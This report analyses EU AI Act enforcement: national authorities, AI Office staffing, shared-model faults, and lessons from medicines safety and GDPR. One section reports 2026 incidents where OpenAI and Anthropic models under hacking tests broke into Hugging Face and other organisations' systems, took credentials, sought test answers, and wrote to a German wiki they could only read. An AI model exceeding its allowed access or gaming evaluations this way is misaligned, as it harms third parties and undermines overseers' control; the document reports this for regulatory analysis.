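Correcting one tool can leave the same fault in other products built on the model. Article 79(4) requires the hiring company to correct its tool throughout the EU, but requires nothing of the Spanish and Swedish companies that use the same model. Spain might have to remove the Latvian tool from its market while a Spanish tool with the same fault stayed on sale. If 40 companies had built hiring tools on the model, authorities might need 40 evaluations to deal with a fault that the laboratory could perhaps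 repair once. The companies' repairs would also differ, and a filter that hides the bias in one tool does not change the model.

The Latvian authority may have one modest way to pressure the laboratory. Article 25(4) requires a supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help the supplier will give. Because this duty is outside the chapter that only the Commission enforces, and the Omnibus made breaches of it punishable, a national authority could arguably fine a laboratory that refused to make such an agreement, once the duty applies in December 2027. That might get the hiring company better information about the bias, but it would not force the laboratory to remove the bias.

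For that, the authority has to ask the Commission to act. If the bias does not breach any of the laboratory's duties, the Commission would have only its broad and untested power to restrict or withdraw a model. Using it would be a drastic response to a fault that might affect only one kind of product.

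## What happened after OpenAI and Anthropic reported hacks by their models in 2026?

In spring 2026, the Commission tried to negotiate access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models because the AI Office could not yet compel AI companies to show it anything. In July, both companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect twelve days after the first disclosure, and the incidents became the first serious case for those powers.

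### Talks on access in spring 2026

The talks concerned models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public authority that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times but did not get access.

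In May, OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company had also started contacting member states. The Commission had not decided who would use the model. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, named the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as candidates. Agence Europe later reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

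ENISA works on cyber defence and cannot enforce the AI Act, so the offer of access to ENISA would not necessarily have helped the AI Office check whether Anthropic was meeting its duties. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the Office's own discussions with Anthropic had not led to access. She added that the company would come under the Office's jurisdiction in August. Regnier said that the Commission would then make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

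### What the companies disclosed in July

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the models went looking for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

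Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's models obtained limited private data and credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the models and data sets Hugging Face's customers use were otherwise unaffected. OpenAI's models had also used four accounts on four other services.

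The announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic did not name. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another of the organisations was a security company. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

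### The Commission's response

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. At least some of these must have been sent before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives for the first requests. The safety questions were fairly general and covered the security of models, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients at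 first, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

Another incident became public on 4 September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki run by German software developers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without making it public, according to a Reuters report carried in ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026). OpenAI said that the incident was unconnected to the Hugging Face breach and that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed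 that the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take (CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

The scientific panel met on 9 October at Virkkunen's request. According to Punto Informatico, she told its members about incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) the same day. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient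 and had asked both companies about the summer's incidents.

On Friday 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press.

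It is not clear whether the October requests were separate from those in August and November. The topics that Virkkunen listed in Dublin closely match the August questions, and she described the November questions as the specific ones about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* counts two requests to each company. That would fit a general request in August and a specific one in November, if October was only when Virkkunen first named the two companies. However, Bloomberg also dates a request about the incidents to October. The panel contributed questions to the AI Office, which would fit either date.

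The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That suggests it had not begun a formal evaluation of either company's models, even though it had insisted in the spring on getting access. The Commission had announced no proceedings by 5 December.

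### Does the Act apply to a model that is still being tested?

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers began to dispute the Commission's authority as soon as the requests became public. Some argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico, however, said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

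Each reading has some support in the text.

| Provision | What it provides | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8), first sentence | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market | Narrow |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release | Narrow |
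| Article 2(8), last sentence | The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions | Broad |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use | Broad |

The Act's wording gives little support to the official's reading. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a company's servers affects that company, but nobody has supplied the model to anyone.

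The sentence on real-world testing looks more promising, since the Hugging Face servers were real. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that the exclusion exists to protect work that stays inside the laboratory, and that it would be perverse to treat a deliberate test outside it more strictly than an accidental one. That seems a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but a court would have to stretch the definition to accept it.

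Both sides can cite Recital 97 in the AI Act's preamble. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but its next sentence excludes models used only for research before release.

Even if a court accepts the official's reading, the Commission would struggle to punish the poor preparation that let the incident happen. If the Act starts to apply only when the model escapes, the laboratory had no duty under the Act to assess the risk of an escape beforehand. The Commission could still insist on an incident report and corrective measures. Yet it apparently has the poor preparation in mind, since Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

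Article 55 is a better basis for that case than the escape. A company with a systemic-risk model on the market must assess the risks of developing it, and the exclusion for testing "prior to" release does not obviously cover tests of a model that customers can already use. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably such a model by July. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face was planned for an upcoming release, and it described only the research model as internal. The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of testing GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

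The Commission's legal position is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did less of the damage. That model repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public data set, while the unreleased research model carried out the main intrusion. For Anthropic, the Commission's position depends largely on whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market when each test took place. Anthropic has said only that the earliest incidents date from April.

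The agents in the German wiki case were allowed to visit the site, so they did not have to leave a closed test environment to reach it, and the official's formula fits their case poorly. If OpenAI was deliberately letting an unreleased model use the live internet, the sentence on real-world testing might fit this case better than it fits the Hugging Face one.

All of these incidents also happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so both companies would have good reason to argue that it cannot fine them for what they did in April, May or July. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after that date, such as an uncorrected risk assessment or an unfiled report.

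Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which makes it awkward for them to argue that the incidents are outside the Commission's remit, and neither appears to have refused to answer. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models it doesn't cover.

### Which authorities knew about the incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the information to the Commission. This was the obvious route because the models were not running in any customer's product, so national market surveillance authorities had no product, such as a hiring tool or chatbot, to investigate.

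It is less clear how formal the reports were. In July, officials described private briefings. Virkkunen told ECO in November that the companies had reported their incidents, but Euractiv had earlier written that OpenAI did not file a formal report on one of them. If OpenAI briefed the Commission before its announcement of 21 July, it did so within about a day of linking its models to the Hugging Face incident, well within the five days the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But a telephone call is not necessarily a report under the Code, and the Commission has not published the filings or their dates. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had reported the German incident.

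Neither company's July account mentions informing any public authority, including the Commission. OpenAI listed the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research as outside helpers, and Anthropic listed METR and its testing partner, Irregular. The Brussels Times' report on the German wiki does not mention a German authority either. With no product involved, it is hard to say which national authority the laboratories should have told. For the wiki, the Bundesnetzagentur would be a sensible choice because it is Germany's single point of contact, but nobody has confirmed that it received anything.

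National data protection and cybersecurity authorities may have heard about the incidents from the victims. An organisation in the EU that loses personal data generally has to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, and operators of essential services have similar duties under NIS2. It is not publicly known whether any victim made such a report. The two that Anthropic managed to reach could not have done so at first, because they had not noticed the intrusions. It is also not known whether any of the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked is in the EU, which may be why the Commission asked.

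ECO's and Bloomberg's accounts of the Commission's response to the hacks do not mention ENISA, which is a little surprising because the agency was a candidate for access to both companies' models in the spring. ENISA may well have helped in private, since the AI Office can consult other bodies without announcing it. National officials had an opportunity to discuss the incidents at the AI Board in November. But the Act does not require the Office to copy national authorities on its questions about models, so those authorities may know little beyond what the press has reported.

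Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press because companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Anthropic's case supports this. Its earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, but when the company started looking on 23 July, it found all three incidents by the next day. At OpenAI, one team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A reporting deadline does not speed up discovery if it starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

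The wiki's owners might have reported the problem sooner, since they could see thousands of unwanted messages in May. But they had no contract with OpenAI and no duty to report under the AI Act, and they may have mistaken the messages for ordinary spam. They could have complained to a German market surveillance authority, but it would have had to work out that the messages came from a laboratory's model and then refer the matter to the AI Office, which could not yet demand an answer from OpenAI.

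## Do the authorities have the staff and organisation for this work?

Many of the national authorities still lack a legal mandate. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but 16 of the 27 had not finished doing so in November 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on Politico's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. The other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval.

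That leaves eleven states that have finished, several of them well after the deadline, which is still an improvement. In September 2025, Kroet's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* reported that seven states had a single point of contact, and the Commission's list had only eight the following spring. But that list showed no contact for Denmark or Finland, although both had laws in force naming one, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute. By 17 June 2026, the overview listed nine states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve that had made partial progress and six with neither. Germany's law followed in July.

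The November count covers only authorities, but a state's contact must be one of its market surveillance authorities, so the six states without an authority cannot have a contact. At most 21 states therefore have a contact, and perhaps only eleven have one with a secure legal basis. Hungary's status is unclear, because the Future of Life Institute lists a government decree that made a minister both authority and contact, while the Commission counts the country as having chosen nobody.

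A state without a contact cannot send the AI Office a formal request to act. All 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but in Croatia, for example, those bodies cannot request a technical test because there is no market surveillance authority to ask.

Some of the rules that the missing authorities should enforce already apply. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and national authorities share its enforcement with the AI Office, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. If a small company in Zagreb sold such an app, built on another company's model, the AI Office would have no power over the app and Croatia would have no designated authority to stop it. The victims could go to court, or hope that an authority in another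 country where the app was sold took up the case.

### Has the Commission taken the late states to court?

The European Commission warned early on that it could open infringement procedures against states that missed the deadline. These procedures start with a formal letter and can end at the Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission in autumn 2026 asking it to open them.

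Estonia may be an early case. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reported on 19 November that the Commission had criticised the country's delay and called for quick action. The Commission announced its regular batch of legal actions against member states the same day (EUbusiness, *November 2026 EU infringements package*, 2026), so the criticism could have been a first formal letter, but ERR News does not describe it as one. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, said the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, after the election due in March 2027. She partly blamed the EU for changing its AI law in the meantime.

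### Are there really 2,000 authorities?

The law firm CMS counts around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU, which seems to contradict all this. It also writes that every member state complied with its duty to notify them.

The figure comes from the Commission's lists of authorities that already inspect ordinary products in 38 categories, including tobacco, fireworks, crystal glass and textile labels. The authorities include Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Some of these inspectors will get AI work, because the authorities that check toys or lifts normally also check the AI inside them. But the AI Act's list of regulated products does not include crystal glass or tobacco, and an authority can appear in the count without its government having decided anything about AI. CMS separately counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights.

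The 2,000 figure is therefore roughly the number of product inspectorates in Europe, some of which may eventually encounter an AI system. The number with a real role under the Act is probably much smaller. If every member state named 15 authorities, as Ireland has, the total would be about 400, plus regional authorities in federal countries.

### Five national designs

How fast a national report reaches the AI Office depends partly on how many bodies handle it first.

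In **Cyprus**, the Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. If an official there suspects that three products share a faulty model, the Commissioner's office can forward the suspicion itself. But a communications regulator then has to judge hiring tools, school software and much else, in a country with few specialists to hire.

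**Ireland** chose 15 existing bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection commission. Several of them could separately encounter the same fault in one model, for example through a bank's credit scorer and a newspaper's chatbot. Ireland's point of contact is a government minister. A new National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2026, coordinate the 15 bodies and give them access to shared technical experts, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The office would be particularly useful in Ireland because incident reports that the AI Office passes to a provider's home state will probably often go there, and the Act does not specify which of the 15 authorities should receive them.

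**Finland** also relies on existing regulators, including its energy authority and medicines agency. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, is the contact. An energy inspector would probably recognise a dangerous fault in grid control software sooner than a general AI regulator would. But the inspector may not think to ask which company's model the software runs on, and without that information Traficom has nothing useful to pass on.

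In **Italy**, the national cybersecurity agency is both the main authority and the point of contact, while the financial regulators keep a role in their own field. The agency receives incident reports under NIS2, so it is well placed to connect an attack on a hospital with the AI model used to help carry it out, but bias in a hiring tool falls well outside its usual work.

**Germany** mixes these designs. Its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, 2026), took effect on 29 July 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises everything that the law does not assign to another authority, but the list of exceptions is long. Product inspectorates supervise AI in the products they already inspect, and the federal states supervise AI in their own public bodies and in the media. BaFin, the financial regulator,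 supervises systems directly connected with regulated financial business. A bank therefore answers to BaFin for its credit scorer and to the Bundesnetzagentur for its hiring tool, as a BaFin statement published by DATEV explains. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) defends this "hybrid approach" by arguing that companies keep the contacts they already know.

Reports leave Germany by two main routes. Most go to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes them on to the EU, though BaFin may report directly if there are legal obstacles to going through the Bundesnetzagentur. But if an authority finds that an AI system breaks the rules and the problem extends beyond Germany, it must notify the Commission through the federal institute for occupational safety, which already handles Germany's alerts about dangerous products. The section on this second route does not mention serious incidents, so those apparently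 take the first, even though EU law sends them through the alert system for dangerous products. One biased hiring tool could then lead to an incident notification from the Bundesnetzagentur and a notice of restriction from the institute, and someone in Brussels would have to notice that both concern the same tool.

Two other parts of the law could help with faults in shared models. A coordination centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur offers the other authorities expert help with difficult cases, so it may see the same problem in several products. The law also requires the Bundesnetzagentur to supply the electronic forms on which the other authorities must report. It could presumably add a field for the underlying model without waiting for the Commission to finish its own form.

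### What does a national authority cost?

The German government's March 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which became this law, estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. The federal cybersecurity office would need another 13 posts and a technical agency for the security services eight, while the occupational safety institute would need five just to pass on its notifications. The bill estimated the cost across all levels of government at about €49 million a year, two-thirds of which would fall on the federal states and municipalities.

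These are estimates of need, and the bill left the federal money to later budgets. Scaling the estimates to Latvia's population would give it less than one specialist, and its plan spreads the work over 12 to 14 authorities. Small countries will have to employ more specialists per person, but it is doubtful that each of Latvia's authorities can employ someone who knows how to test a language model.

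CMS also doubts that most authorities could make use of their power to demand a provider's source code, because it expects the code would often be too long, too changeable and too hard for them to interpret.

### The AI Office's staff

In mid-2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing a reply by Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, probably the same unit at a different date.

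On 31 July, the Commission announced 38 more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes their job as monitoring AI companies. The figure matches the number of new posts in the Commission's estimate for the Omnibus (53, less the 15 that existing staff could fill), which suggests that these are the same posts. If so, they are for supervising chatbots and platforms and running the EU-level sandbox, and they have not enlarged the team that tests the most powerful models. This is consistent with a September count in the New York Times, which still put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

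Forty people is a small staff for following up the August requests to more than 30 companies and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Evaluating one frontier model could occupy several specialists for weeks. The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and thought the Commission worked too slowly for the subject.

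In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech summary, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Funding for these staff will have to compete with other spending in the EU budget.

Outside experts fill part of the gap. The European Commission announced that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying that AI-enabled systems behave safely. The 60 members of the scientific panel add a wide range of skills, but they have other jobs, and national authorities can also ask for their help. Split equally among the member states, the panel would provide a little over two experts for each country and none for the AI Office.

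The Commission also has to coordinate its own departments. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so one team supervises the service under that law, while the AI Office supervises both the service and its underlying model under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the main remaining gap here is institutional and recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments.

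### Should the expertise be in one place?

Pakosta would prefer a central EU authority to 27 national ones. This is a marked change for Estonia, whose delegation had objected to centralisation in February. Having to set up a national authority may have made a central one more appealing.

The case for centralisation is strongest for testing models. Few people can do this work, laboratories pay them far more than governments do, and it would be wasteful for 27 countries to compete for them. Ireland and Germany have reached a similar conclusion on a smaller scale, and each planned a central pool of experts for its sector regulators.

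But the AI Office also depends on other people to tell it when something is wrong, because its small central team cannot read complaints from the whole EU in 24 languages or know how recruiters in Riga use a ranking. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to enforce the Act selectively, in response to complaints. If so, what the Office investigates will depend on who sends it evidence. When enforcement began, the Commission said that its effectiveness would also depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

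Both arguments seem right, and they mostly concern different work. But the missing national authorities leave gaps in Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, whose main languages few people elsewhere in the EU speak. Models may well perform worse in these languages than in English or German, and officials in Brussels are unlikely to discover for themselves a fault that appears only in Croatian. Doubling the safety unit would help the Office test such a fault once somebody had reported it, but would do much less to get it reported.

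### Is the AI Office independent enough?

Austria's objection to the AI Office's place inside the Commission mainly concerned the police and the courts. A more general worry is that the commissioners responsible for enforcement must also consider trade and economic growth. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Most of the relevant companies are American, and McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology firms had annoyed President Trump. An official who wanted to recall an American model would need approval from people who are also considering the risk of tariffs.

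According to the same report, however, the EU imposed fines worth billions of euros on large technology companies in the week before the AI Office gained its powers. Political leadership evidently does not stop the Commission from acting against these companies, and they can challenge its decisions in court. Delay is harder to challenge, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission is waiting for evidence or for a better moment.

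Some national authorities are also close to politics. Ireland made a minister its contact. In Germany, the chamber that oversees AI used by the police, border authorities and courts takes no instructions, but its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. Independence is weaker still in the German rule for tax. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement, and if they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry would then be supervising an authority within its own remit, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that national authorities be independent.

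Both levels also promote the technology they oversee. Abate's job at the AI Office covers innovation and adoption as well as testing, and Klaus Müller, president of the Bundesnetzagentur, describes his agency as an "enabler". Companies may speak more openly to an office that also helps them, but this dual role gives officials a reason to hope that a problem is small.

In September 2026, a group of experts proposed a European digital agency to close the enforcement gap across the EU's digital laws (Euronews, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026). Depending on its design, the agency could also make investigators somewhat more independent of commissioners. It would need new legislation and would recruit from the same small group of people who can test a frontier model.

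## What do medicines safety and data protection show about shared supervision?

The EU has had a central medicines agency since 1995. Data protection has no central body that investigates companies, so one national authority leads each case that crosses a border. Regulators in both fields have spent years on problems that the AI Act now raises: finding a common cause behind reports from many countries, and getting one authority to act on what another has seen.

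### How reports about medicines come together

Suppose a patient in Riga loses some hearing after starting a new drug. The patient, a doctor or a pharmacist can report this to Latvia's medicines agency or to the manufacturer. Whoever receives the report must send it to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) database for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They have 15 days if the reaction is serious and 90 days if it is not. The AI Act's normal limit is also 15 days. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the reaction, because the database collects *suspected* reactions.

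In 2025, the EudraVigilance database received 1,765,581 reports about medicines already on sale, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies sent about 86 percent of them and national agencies the rest. About a quarter concerned reactions that were not serious, and almost two-thirds came from outside the EEA.

Pooling these reports works only if each substance and reaction is recorded under one name. An active substance can be sold under dozens of brand names, so EMA keeps a dictionary with more than 1.4 million product entries and matches reported names to substances. In 2025 it recoded 84,358 names. MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, does the same for reactions, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are counted together. EMA also checked 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates, which arise when, for example, a doctor and a manufacturer report the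 same patient.

### How a statistical signal appears

EudraVigilance receives almost 5,000 reports a day, too many for anyone to read, so EMA and the national agencies start with statistics. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains the usual method, which compares proportions. If *a* of the *n* reports on a drug mention a particular reaction, and *c* of the *m* reports on all other medicines mention it, the ratio of the two proportions is (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*c*/*m*).

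Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of the 2,000 reports on the Riga patient's drug (2 percent) mention hearing loss, compared with 5,000 of a million reports on other medicines (0.5 percent). The ratio is 4. One report out of 50 would give the same ratio but could easily be chance, so agencies often look at the lower end of a confidence interval instead. For a 95 percent interval, the lower end is about 2.9 with 40 reports and 0.6 with one. A lower end above 1 suggests that the reaction is over-represented. Agencies usually also require a minimum number of reports.

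Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. The ratio is also still useful when doctors under-report, as long as they do so to about the same degree for all drugs and reactions. This matters because most reactions never reach the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that people had reported. In the median study, 94 percent had gone unreported. In the five hospital studies that looked separately at more serious reactions, the median was 95 percent.

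The review is twenty years old, and reporting has become easier since. But *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, a more recent Swiss study, cites earlier findings that the authorities received reports of only 3 to 12 percent of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions.

### What the agencies do with a signal

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies divide the screening. EMA monitors drugs with an EU-wide licence. A lead member state monitors each of 1,695 substances in nationally licensed drugs on behalf of the others. In 2025 the agencies worked from 14,555 statistical summaries, about half of them monthly.

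Most potential signals lead to no further action. EMA reviewed 1,201 of them in 2025, about two-thirds from EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific papers. It closed 894 and sent 33 to its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), whose members come mainly from national agencies. The member states contributed another 27. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new warnings or other changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a full review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

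Manufacturers found much less. Between 2018 and 2025, companies in a pilot monitored the database for selected substances and sent the authorities 61 separate signal notifications. The authorities considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies can also raise concerns in their periodic safety reports, so the pilot does not show that they ignore problems. The pilot is still some reason not to rely on AI laboratories to find patterns in incidents involving their own models.

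The full review concerned Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. According to EMA's *PRAC-ETF considerations on the use of Ixchiq live attenuated virus vaccine* (2025), the vaccine's trials had included only about 350 people over 65. In early 2025, during a large outbreak in France's overseas territories, a French vaccination campaign began with over-65s who had other illnesses. By 30 April, the manufacturer had reported 15 serious cases worldwide, including nine in the EU, of which eight were French. France had already recommended pausing vaccination of over-65s on 25 April.

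On 5 May the Commission asked for a review, and PRAC recommended a temporary EU-wide ban on vaccinating people aged 65 and over. By July it had identified 28 serious cases, three of them fatal. It still recommended lifting the ban, because older people may also benefit most from protection. It advised giving the vaccine only to people with a significant risk of infection, whatever their age. EMA's committee for human medicines agreed on 24 July. On 12 September, a little over four months after the review began, the Commission made the outcome binding.

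EMA says EudraVigilance was central to assessing this signal, but the French authorities were closer to the patients and acted first. Eight of the nine EU cases were in one country, so pooling European reports could not have added much at that stage. Laboratory tests also found the vaccine strain of the virus in two 84-year-old patients, which is more direct evidence than any ratio. The number of doses was uncertain too. EMA put worldwide use at about 43,400 doses when the review began, but *Ixchiq*, its later summary of the case, gives about 36,000 for the same point.

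National policies still differ. Vidal's *Vaccin IXCHIQ* reports that EMA narrowed the vaccine's use again in 2026, to people at high risk of infection, but that France continues to advise against it for anyone aged 65 or over.

### Could AI incident reports work the same way?

The AI Act's reporting duties are the beginnings of such a system, but the Act has no register of model codes, no standard vocabulary for failures and no duty to screen the reports at fixed intervals. According to EMA's guideline, automated screening requires classification schemes for products and events. Adding the model's name to the incident form would therefore be only a first step towards pooling reports, because someone would also have to maintain the list of names.

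The AI Act also lacks a useful rule about where reports go. When a manufacturer's report of a reaction to a medicine reaches EudraVigilance, EMA forwards it to the medicines agency of the country where the reaction happened, if that country is in the EEA. EMA forwarded 287,551 such reports in 2025. The AI Office could easily do the same, so that a report of the death in Porto would reach Portugal as well as the provider's home state.

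Other differences are harder to remove. A drug contains the same substance in Riga as in Madrid, and from one year to the next. An AI developer can replace a model in a month, and the instructions added by each company using the model change how it behaves. Even if every version had its own code, many would have too few reports for a meaningful ratio. EMA's guideline also suggests looking for sudden rises in the number of reports on a product. For medicines, a rise can reveal a manufacturing fault, and for AI it might reveal a bad update. According to the guideline, however, researchers have done little to test how well this method works.

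The ratio could also mislead. Suppose companies use one model mainly in hiring tools and another mainly in tutoring software. The model in the hiring tools would have a larger share of reports about wrongly rejected applicants even if it were the fairer of the two. Comparing only hiring tools would help, but the guideline warns that dividing a small database into subgroups may bring no benefit. And if all the leading models had learned the same bias from similar data, the ratio would look normal for each of them.

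AI oversight also has no real equivalent of the doctor who reports a suspected drug reaction. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many drug safety signals begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important. A rejected job applicant rarely sees anyone with both the training to suspect the software and a reason to report it.

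Suspicions are easier to test with AI, though. An official can run the same job application through the same model a hundred times, provided the laboratory has kept that version, whereas nobody can keep giving the Riga patient the drug to see whether the hearing loss returns. Five good reports and a working copy of the model may be more useful than five hundred reports without one. Requiring laboratories to preserve old versions would arguably improve AI oversight more than copying EMA's statistics.

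### How data protection authorities share a case

National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment usually leads. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* describes this arrangement, known as the *one-stop shop*. Ireland's authority leads for many large technology companies.

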